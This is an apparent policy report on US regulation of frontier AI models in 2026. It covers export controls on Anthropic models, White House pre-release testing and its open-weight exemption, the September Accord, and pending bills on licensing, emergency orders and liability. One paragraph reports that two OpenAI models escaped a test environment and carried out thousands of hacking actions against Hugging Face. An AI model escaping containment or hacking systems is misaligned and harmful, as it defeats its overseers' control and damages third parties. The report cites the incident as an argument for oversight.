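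Lutnick's letter cited two legal powers. One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says no government had previously used these powers to require a worldwide licence for every foreign person.

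The legal case was weakest on whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Fable's users never receive the weights. The government could answer that rivals can use their access to distil the model. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

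Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to use equipment for cyberattacks. That is a better argument for blocking those answers than for blocking the whole model. To justify the wider ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

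The Diffusion Rule's classification for model weights was technically still in the regulations in June 2026, but it controlled only transfers of weights, so it would not have solved this problem.

The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick exempted approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June but reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard against the reported technique and agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models.

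A customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority. The government withdrew the order without conceding the point. In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that licence applications normally need sign-off from other departments but such letters don't (S&P Global, 2026). He added that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if companies did not follow the voluntary testing framework the White House ordered in June.

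While it lasted, this was a licence requirement in the strict sense. It was much less predictable than the one the Center for AI Policy had proposed, because it had no compute threshold, published criteria or decision deadline. It would have affected American universities with foreign students even if Anthropic had managed to keep its models running for citizens. The fundamental-research exclusion would not have covered those students' access, because Anthropic's models did not come from the universities' research.

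### Whether the power reaches published weights

Offering weights for download is much more clearly an export than answering questions through a website. BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But the regulations exclude published information, including openly available weights, and the military-intelligence power that Lutnick cited applies only to items the regulations cover. A similar letter therefore probably could not require a licence for weights that anyone can already download. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exclusion as a defence, but the defence would fit an open-weight developer far better, since Anthropic had kept its weights private.

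BIS could try to narrow the exclusion for published material. Encryption software offers a precedent, because publishing it doesn't automatically free it from export controls. But the exclusion also protects free access to information, so a new exception for model weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Even if the exception survived, a model that people had already downloaded would be "beyond anyone's power to withdraw", according to Just Security.

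A letter sent before release would be more effective. The weights would still be unpublished, so BIS could require a licence before the developer gave them to any foreign person. The developer might argue that posting the weights for everyone would make them published, and so exempt. The government might reply that a company cannot escape a licence requirement by doing what requires the licence. The exclusion's purpose favours the developer, but publishing first and arguing afterwards would be a serious legal risk. Anthropic complied with its order the same day, even though it disagreed.

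American letters also do little to control models that Chinese companies publish. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out around the time of the ban. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, had asked Lutnick whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability that worried him. The later British and American tests suggest that these models fell slightly short of it. The order therefore withheld a capability that open models couldn't yet provide, though they were only months behind.

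### Remote access to chips

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in other countries until BIS changed the rules on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres already serving them have 90 days to get a licence. The rule does not restrict publishing model weights.

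The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" at one data centre or several linked ones. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value it handles. For an H100 that is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the realistic speed used for the earlier cost estimates, that many chips would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years for 10^26. They could train the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in just over three days.

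A Chinese university could do a lot of research below that limit. However, the limit appears to count all of a data centre's customers from the listed countries together, so a university renting 20 chips might lose access because a large Chinese company used the same operator. BIS refers to both "companies" and any "entity" headquartered in those countries, so universities probably count.

The rule may have its largest effect on people who use Chinese open models elsewhere. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, but expects this to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Unless another developer released a comparable model sooner, defenders would have more time to prepare for open models that are better at hacking, and academics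 would wait longer for a better model to study.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they meet reporting conditions, but local universities are not. A laboratory in São Paulo can download an open model the day it comes out, but may have to wait for its supplier to get a licence for the chips to run it.

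## White House pre-release testing and the 2026 dispute over open weights

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government test their most capable models before release. The order did not create a licence. When officials worked out the details in August, they exempted open-weight models. Critics doubt that the testing is really voluntary. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer can withdraw a dangerous closed model but not an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

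### The June order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The partners get the model early, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

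The classified test covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that a May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with each model, while some in the industry wanted 14 days.

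The signed order states that its testing section does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or publishing a model. This limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law against Anthropic without breaching the order. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

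### What the August framework covers

On 4 August, officials showed the finished framework to about a dozen AI companies but did not publish it, so the public knows about it mainly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them afterwards. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that officials wanted to review only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and that American open-weight models were exempt. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave a similar account based on several other briefings, and reported that the definition of a covered model included the word "closed-source". *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption.

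| Model | Do officials ask to test it before release? |
|---|---|
| Closed American model with state-of-the-art hacking abilities | Yes |
| Closed American model behind the frontier | Probably not |
| American open-weight model | No |
| Chinese open-weight model | No |

The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Ramkumar's sources expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part. University models are very unlikely to qualify, since they are usually open and well behind the frontier.

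During a review, the company has to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. These conditions would be awkward for an open project that publishes intermediate versions of its model during training, because it has no single release date.

Axios reports that the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models that developers have already released. This protects the models after release, when a restriction would achieve the least. It doesn't stop the Commerce Department from sending an open-weight developer a letter before release, which it might do under export law.

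The exemption for open models may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies at the same meetings that they might extend the framework to these models. Open-weight developers would find it hard to plan for this because officials had largely left them out of the preview, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret more than a month after the meetings.

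### The charge of de facto licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The argument depends on events before August. On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline. Two weeks later OpenAI, which had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, gave the model only to a small group of partners at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had approved a wider release. The Center concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together let the government decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

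Some conservatives and libertarians agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which also opposed SB 1047, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" (Fortune, 2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) more cautiously described the order as voluntary in form but with a significant new system for reviewing models before release.

The administration's formal answer is that the order itself disclaims mandatory licensing. Mitchell reports two defences of the secrecy: national security and the fact that the framework is still changing. Neil Chilson, who had attacked the Center for AI Policy's bill, accepted that the government might have good reasons to classify the tests but saw none for hiding how the programme works.

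The framework is not formally a licence, because a developer that hears nothing from the government can release its model. But OpenAI waited, just after the government had shown that it could force a competitor's models offline within hours. It also held back its next group of products until officials had finished the framework. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later raised safety concerns. The Center's description therefore fits the leading closed models fairly well, at least for the summer of 2026.

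It fits open-weight models poorly, since nobody asks their developers to submit anything. But the Center still wants the law to cover open models. It wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, including open-weight ones, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

### The July letter and Anthropic's case for slowing down

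The dispute over open weights developed alongside the framework. In an April memorandum, the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. By July, Chinese open models had become a separate controversy, and Moonshot was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

On 24 July a coalition that included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google published a letter opposing premature restrictions on open weights. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* reports that more than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories argued that companies, universities and public institutions could adapt a downloadable model without paying to train their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They said users could also control where the model runs and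 what happens to their data. They acknowledged that developers may have little oversight of a model after release, and that later versions can be hard to identify.

These are good reasons to want open models in general, but they apply equally to harmless and dangerous models, so they can't settle whether a company should publish a particular one. Many of the signatories also had a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft hosts them for customers.

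In the same month, two closed OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. The incident strengthened the case for government oversight, but it provides little evidence about the danger of open weights. A government review shortly before release might not have prevented the incident, because the models escaped during OpenAI's own testing.

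Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick the week before officials presented the framework. Nvidia's staff also took part in the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company had some influence on the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* offers another possible explanation: the administration wanted more American open models to compete with Chinese ones.

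Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. After a White House meeting in September, Amodei said that AI had "very real risks" and that companies had to work together to win the race safely. Huang said at the same event that innovation and safety did not conflict (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

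A slowdown would affect open weights even if it applied only to closed models. If open-weight developers kept their current pace, they would catch up, and the most capable models might then be ones that nobody could withdraw. But open-weight developers who rely on distilling closed models would probably slow down too. A slowdown with the same exemption as the August framework would therefore risk letting open models catch up, and the size of that risk would depend on how much they rely on closed ones.

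### Whether the exemption makes sense

A test result can prevent the release of a dangerous open-weight model only in the weeks before publication. Anthropic could withdraw Fable and restore it with a new safeguard, but Nvidia could not do the same with a model whose weights it had published. The framework thus gives the government an early look at the models that are easiest to correct after release. Paul Roetzer, founder of the AI company SmarterX, has argued that the plan's logic is unsound.

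The exemption also depends on how a company releases its model, not on what the model can do. If two companies trained models that were equally good at hacking, officials would ask to test the one kept on its developer's servers but not the one anyone could download.

The exemption can reasonably be defended as long as open models are months behind closed ones. When a closed model reaches a new level of hacking ability, the NSA can study it and warn defenders before an open model catches up. The June order provides for this by telling agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate, and to set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. Testing a weaker open model afterwards would add less information, and officials can download and test it once it is public.

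Testing could also put American developers at a disadvantage. In early December, Amazon's Ergo already lagged the closed frontier by almost twice as much time as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. A 30-day review would make it harder for an American company to close that gap, while Chinese companies would be free to ignore the request. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", Alibaba's family of open models.

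This defence is fairly strong for the American open models of 2026, but it would weaken if one caught up with closed models, because the exemption, as reported, would still apply. Officials could instead exempt only open models that are clearly less capable than a closed model the government has already tested, and invite developers of stronger ones to submit them. On current measurements this would still exempt every American open model, so it would burden their developers very little. For the stronger models, officials would have to test versions with the safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b.

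### The September Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole process.

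The Accord covers companies "training and deploying frontier models", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, and the reported commitments make no exception for open weights. If Nvidia trained a frontier model and planned to publish the weights, it would presumably be expected to follow all four steps before release. An auditor could check, for example, whether the company had tested what happens when someone fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals.

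The commitments are much harder to apply after release. Companies promise to monitor their models "during training and deployment", but Nvidia cannot monitor copies on other people's computers. The companies also promise that their models will not hack systems "in unintended ways". In the hospital example, the customer intends the attack, so the laboratory could argue that this promise does not cover it. The wording seems aimed at accidents such as the one at Hugging Face.

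The Accord may not cover many open models. Neither Amazon nor any Chinese company signed it, so it does not cover Ergo or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nvidia and Meta could also argue that an open model months behind the best closed ones is not a frontier model.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump argued that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the agreement a start, and the signatories left open the possibility that it could become law. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, according to Mascellino. The Accord does not require companies to get the government's permission before releasing a model.

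### Open releases in return for antitrust protection

In October, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed a different approach to open weights in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can jointly counter security threats such as theft and distillation. The paper proposes that Congress grant this protection on condition that the laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

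The proposal is partly a response to the popularity of Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The Institute argues that developers choose them partly because American companies release open models too irregularly to plan around. The leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. Regular American releases would give users an alternative to models that follow Beijing's content rules and were much easier to manipulate in independent tests. Many companies could host the same published weights, and competition among them would push prices towards the cost of computing.

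A laboratory could decline the bargain and release its models as it does now, so this is not a general licensing system. If it accepted, the evaluation would work much like a licence, because a model would have to pass before the laboratory published it. This reverses the August framework, under which officials don't test open models.

The two halves of the bargain could conflict. A laboratory that feared distillation might be happy for its model to fail the evaluation if it could then keep the weights private and still keep the antitrust protection. If failing meant losing the protection, the evaluator would be under pressure to pass a dangerous model. One solution would be to let the laboratory substitute an older or smaller model that passed, although it might choose one that nobody wanted to use.

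Universities would gain a more dependable supply of American models to study, without needing approval for their own. But the trade requires legislation, because the president can't exempt companies from antitrust law by executive order.

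## The 2026 bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward several proposals to replace parts of the White House's voluntary AI arrangements with law. None has been enacted. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licence by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The other proposals rely on testing, audits and emergency powers.

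| Text | What triggers it | Permission before release | Publishing weights | Modified copies | Universities and nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | More than 10^26 FLOP | No, but developers must join a federal testing programme | Counts as deployment | A substantial modifier becomes a developer | No evident exemption |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 10^26 FLOP; further duties depend on revenue and AI spending | No | Counts as deployment | Emergency orders cover them, but bind few of their holders | No exemption |
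| FRONTIER Act, revised | Frontier models | No, but the government could block dangerous models | No change reported | No change reported | No change reported |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Yes | Presumably needs approval | No rule reported | No exemption reported |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models | Tests come first, and the Commerce Secretary could block release | Presumably counts as release | Disputed | No exemption reported |

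### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who proposed licensing in a 2023 outline, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that deployed such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

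The ban applies only to developers that do not take part in the tests. A developer that took part could release a model that did badly, so the testing requirement is not a licence, although slow testing could delay a release. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could recommend licensing.

Giving the government a copy of the weights is little burden for an open-weight developer, who is about to release them to everyone. The bill is harder to apply to modified copies, because it defines a developer to include anyone who substantially modifies a covered system. A court could decide either way whether a cheap but important change, like the stranger's in the hospital example, counts as substantial.

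*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in mid-September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The bill was probably this one or a successor.

### From the Great American AI Act to FRONTIER

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered only frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue. Its stricter duties applied to those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, ArcaMax reported. A research university could easily have exceeded the $500 million threshold, as it can under California law.

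Seven weeks later, the two representatives introduced the draft's rules on frontier models as a separate bill, a pace that the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* called fast for Congress on anything. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any entity that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each release; report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours |
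| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register |
| Very large | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a verification organisation |

None of these duties requires permission to release a model. Large developers must register and pay a fee, as in New York and Illinois, but officials couldn't refuse to register a developer because its model is dangerous. The bill would license only the verification organisations, which would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. The benefits of open release could therefore count in a developer's favour, which they could not under most of the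 criteria in the Center for AI Policy's bill.

A verification organisation has reason to be strict about open weights, though. It can lose its licence if a model it assessed turns out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which may not exist once the weights are published.

The spending test suits universities much better than California's revenue test. A university with $10 billion in revenue stays in the lowest tier unless it spends $1 billion on AI in three years. But FRONTIER omits the earlier draft's $50 million minimum, so it covers a nonprofit laboratory with no income that trains a large enough model.

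Developers in the lowest tier also face more risk under FRONTIER than under the state laws, which fine only large developers for breaking the reporting rules. FRONTIER's penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to every frontier developer, and each day counts as a separate violation. A university that posted its report ten days late could in theory owe $10 million.

### Weights in the July text

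The July text defines deployment as California does, so a developer that publishes weights must publish its report at the same time or earlier.

Some companies sell access to a model first and publish its weights later. The bill addresses this by listing the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new report. A change meets that definition only if it makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, and a company could argue that publishing the weights of an old model, well behind the frontier, does not. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the criteria.

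As in the state laws, the duty to secure weights covers only "nonpublic" ones. The incident rules fit open-weight models less well. An incident includes unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights, even if it harms nobody. A fully permissive licence authorises fine-tuning. But if the licence forbids removing safeguards, doing so is unauthorised, and the laboratory has to report it within 72 hours of learning about it. A popular model could attract many such changes. The laboratory could avoid these reports by dropping the restriction from its licence, so a law meant to improve safety would discourage licence terms that protect safeguards.

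FRONTIER covers more hacking than the state laws do because it also counts help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available, even when a person directs the attack. The harm threshold is the same as in the state laws, so one hospital break-in would normally fall below it, but a customer's use of the altered model against hospitals across the country might meet it.

The bill doesn't make clear whether help counts as "publicly available" if another downloadable model already provides it. If it does, a new open model no better than existing ones would pose no catastrophic risk of this kind, much as in NTIA's comparison. A separate exclusion for public information suggests that such help doesn't count, because it covers only information available from "a source other than a foundation model".

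### Emergency orders before and after publication

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover every frontier developer, including a university in the lowest tier. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would take effect on delivery and last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

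An order issued before publication would temporarily ban release, and could work well if the Secretary learned about the danger in time. A very large developer's verification organisation must report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, and large developers normally report on their internal models every three months. Developers in the lowest tier have no routine filing to make before release, so the Secretary might first hear of a start-up's or university's model on the day anyone could download it.

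After publication, an order could require the laboratory to take down its official download and stop serving the model. It would also bind the laboratory's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew about the order and acted "in concert or participation" with them. A repository carrying the official download would probably have to remove it, and so would a cloud company hosting the model under a contract with the laboratory. The order probably wouldn't bind the hosting company in the hospital example, which got its copy from the stranger and has no dealings with the laboratory. Federal courts use a very similar phrase in injunctions and don't normally apply it to people who act independently.

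By default, an order also covers fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model. This stops the laboratory from evading the order by publishing a slightly altered copy, but the order doesn't bind a stranger who has his own version, so he could keep using it. The Secretary could send him a separate order only if he counted as a frontier developer himself. That depends on whether the compute used to train the original model counts toward his total, which is also unsettled under the state laws.

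Even the official download might soon return, because the Secretary must rescind an order if lifting it would not present an imminent catastrophic risk. The laboratory could argue that restoring its download would add no risk because thousands of copies were already in circulation, and this argument gets stronger the further the model has spread.

An order would still be useful for the largest models, which most people can use only through a hosting company. It would be more useful if it also bound every company that sold access to the model, whether or not that company worked with the developer.

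The emergency power doesn't cover models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, however dangerous they are. A model in Kimi K3.1 Pro's size class, with 3 trillion parameters and 100 billion of them used for each token, would take about 6 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 40 trillion tokens. The developer would have to train it on about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to amend the law to cover models trained with less compute.

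FRONTIER would make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer would get written reasons, deadlines and a hearing, none of which the June letter guaranteed Anthropic. But officials could still try to restrict a model on other grounds, such as the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, which the June letter cited.

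### Trahan's revision

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Obernolte was still discussing the new version with her in early December but had not formally joined it.

The revision keeps the verification organisations and the government's power to block dangerous models. The main reported change is that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider the revision the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. They mention no new rules on weights, modified copies or universities, so the July text is the best, though uncertain, guide to those questions.

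### Approval under the MONITOR Act

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a press release on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues describe it as "a full-on licensing regime" in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would take part in the evaluations, as under FRONTIER. If the regulator did not respond, the developer would have to wait to release its model.

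Developers would probably find it harder to get approval for open-weight models. A regulator could approve a closed model on incomplete evidence and order changes later, but a careful regulator would ask for more proof and take longer before allowing weights to be published.

It matters a lot whether the approval covers a model or only a particular way of releasing it. If a company approved to sell access to a model through its own servers could then publish the weights without new approval, the regulator would have approved the model on the assumption that the company's filters and monitoring would stay in place. FRONTIER's July text addresses this by treating the release of weights as a modification, and a licensing law would need a similar rule.

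It would also need a rule for fine-tuned versions. If every version required approval, most small developers would stop fine-tuning covered models. If only expensive modifications required it, as in S.B. 1047, the stranger would not need approval. It might be better to require approval when someone removes safeguards the original approval depended on, but that would be difficult to enforce against a person working alone in another country.

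Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The comparison is reasonable for closed models, but the bill would reverse the current approach to open-weight models unless it also adopted the August framework's exemption for American ones, which their account doesn't mention.

### Tests and standards in the SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. It was the only bipartisan text of the three, as Maloy is a Republican. Jacobs said the bill would include "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that posed a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

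Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Because this power is a veto, a model that passed its tests could presumably be released unless the Secretary objected. But since the tests must come first, a shortage of evaluators could delay a release as much as a slow licensing office could.

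For open-weight models, the content of the standards matters more than the veto. If the standards required safeguards to survive determined fine-tuning, almost no model with a dangerous capability could qualify to have its weights published.

The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. An open-weight developer that is catching up may improve faster than the leading company while remaining behind it. A limit based on the developer's own previous model would slow it down, whereas one based on the frontier might not affect it.

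The Secretary would get the emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If open models keep trailing closed ones by as much as they do now, they will match the best closed models of December 2026 long before those measures start.

### Whether liability would end open releases

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties" (Hashim et al.). Critics claim this would end open-weight release because developers would be liable for fine-tuned versions they could not see or control.

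The claim depends partly on what "unintended" means. If the rule covers only actions that nobody asked for, as the similar promise in the September Accord seems to, it would not make the laboratory liable for the hospital attack. If it covers anything the developer didn't intend, it includes almost every kind of misuse, and the critics have a strong case.

The claim also assumes that a model still legally belongs to its original developer after someone else has changed it. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes a published model to handle purchasing and connects it to a bank account, and the model hacks a supplier to get a lower price. There is a good argument for holding the start-up responsible, because it chose the training data and gave the model its access. The laboratory would find it very hard to insure against having to pay for every such failure, but it would face much less liability if the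 law transferred responsibility to the start-up.

The critics' conclusion goes further than the reported wording, which refers to developers and "their models" and doesn't establish that every derivative is included. They are right that a broad version could stop wealthy American companies from publishing weights, since those companies have the most to lose in court. But developers beyond the practical reach of American courts could keep publishing, so open releases would be more likely to move abroad than to end. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking input, and a clause stating when responsibility passes to someone who modifies a model would resolve much of the dispute.

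The same criticism would not apply to FRONTIER's July text, which gives victims no new right to sue developers. Its clause on modified models applies only to emergency orders. But Trahan has also proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). If Congress passed both bills, an open-weight developer could face more risk from the CLAIM Act than from FRONTIER.

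### Federal preemption and published weights

Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters especially for open weights, because a company can block a state's residents from its hosted service but can't realistically keep a public download out of one state. Without preemption, an open-weight developer may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere.

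According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, the draft's three-year preemption would have left generally applicable laws alone but could have displaced the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The legal scholar Charlie Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework so far but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

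FRONTIER's July text covers fewer subjects. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The restriction has no expiry date. Despite the word "new", the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names all three existing state laws as targets. States could still regulate companies that deploy other people's models, so they could give the hosting company duties that the current state laws omit.

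The July text's preemption clause would override state rules for anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size, but the bill's own duties start at 10^26 FLOP. The bill would not require the developer of an open model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP to disclose the model's catastrophic risks, and states could not require it either. New York's university exemption would also lose most of its value, because universities would have to follow federal rules that contain no such exemption.

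In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and preempt state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two days after that report, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate asking for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, with states free to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws.

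| Text | Latest known status | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026; its frontier rules became FRONTIER | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925 | Overrides laws on three subjects |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Under negotiation in mid-September | Overrides state AI laws |
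| FRONTIER Act, revised | Before Congress by 4 December, without Obernolte | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | Announced on 3 December | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft published on 2 December | Leaves stronger laws in place |

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

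## What the rules would ask of universities and nonprofit laboratories

California's S.B. 53, its counterparts in New York and Illinois, and the FRONTIER Act all start at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. No university or nonprofit laboratory has announced a model trained with that much, so their duties under these American measures are still hypothetical. The European Union's rules start at 10^23 FLOP, which several of these laboratories have passed, so most of their present duties come from European law.

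### The largest noncommercial models

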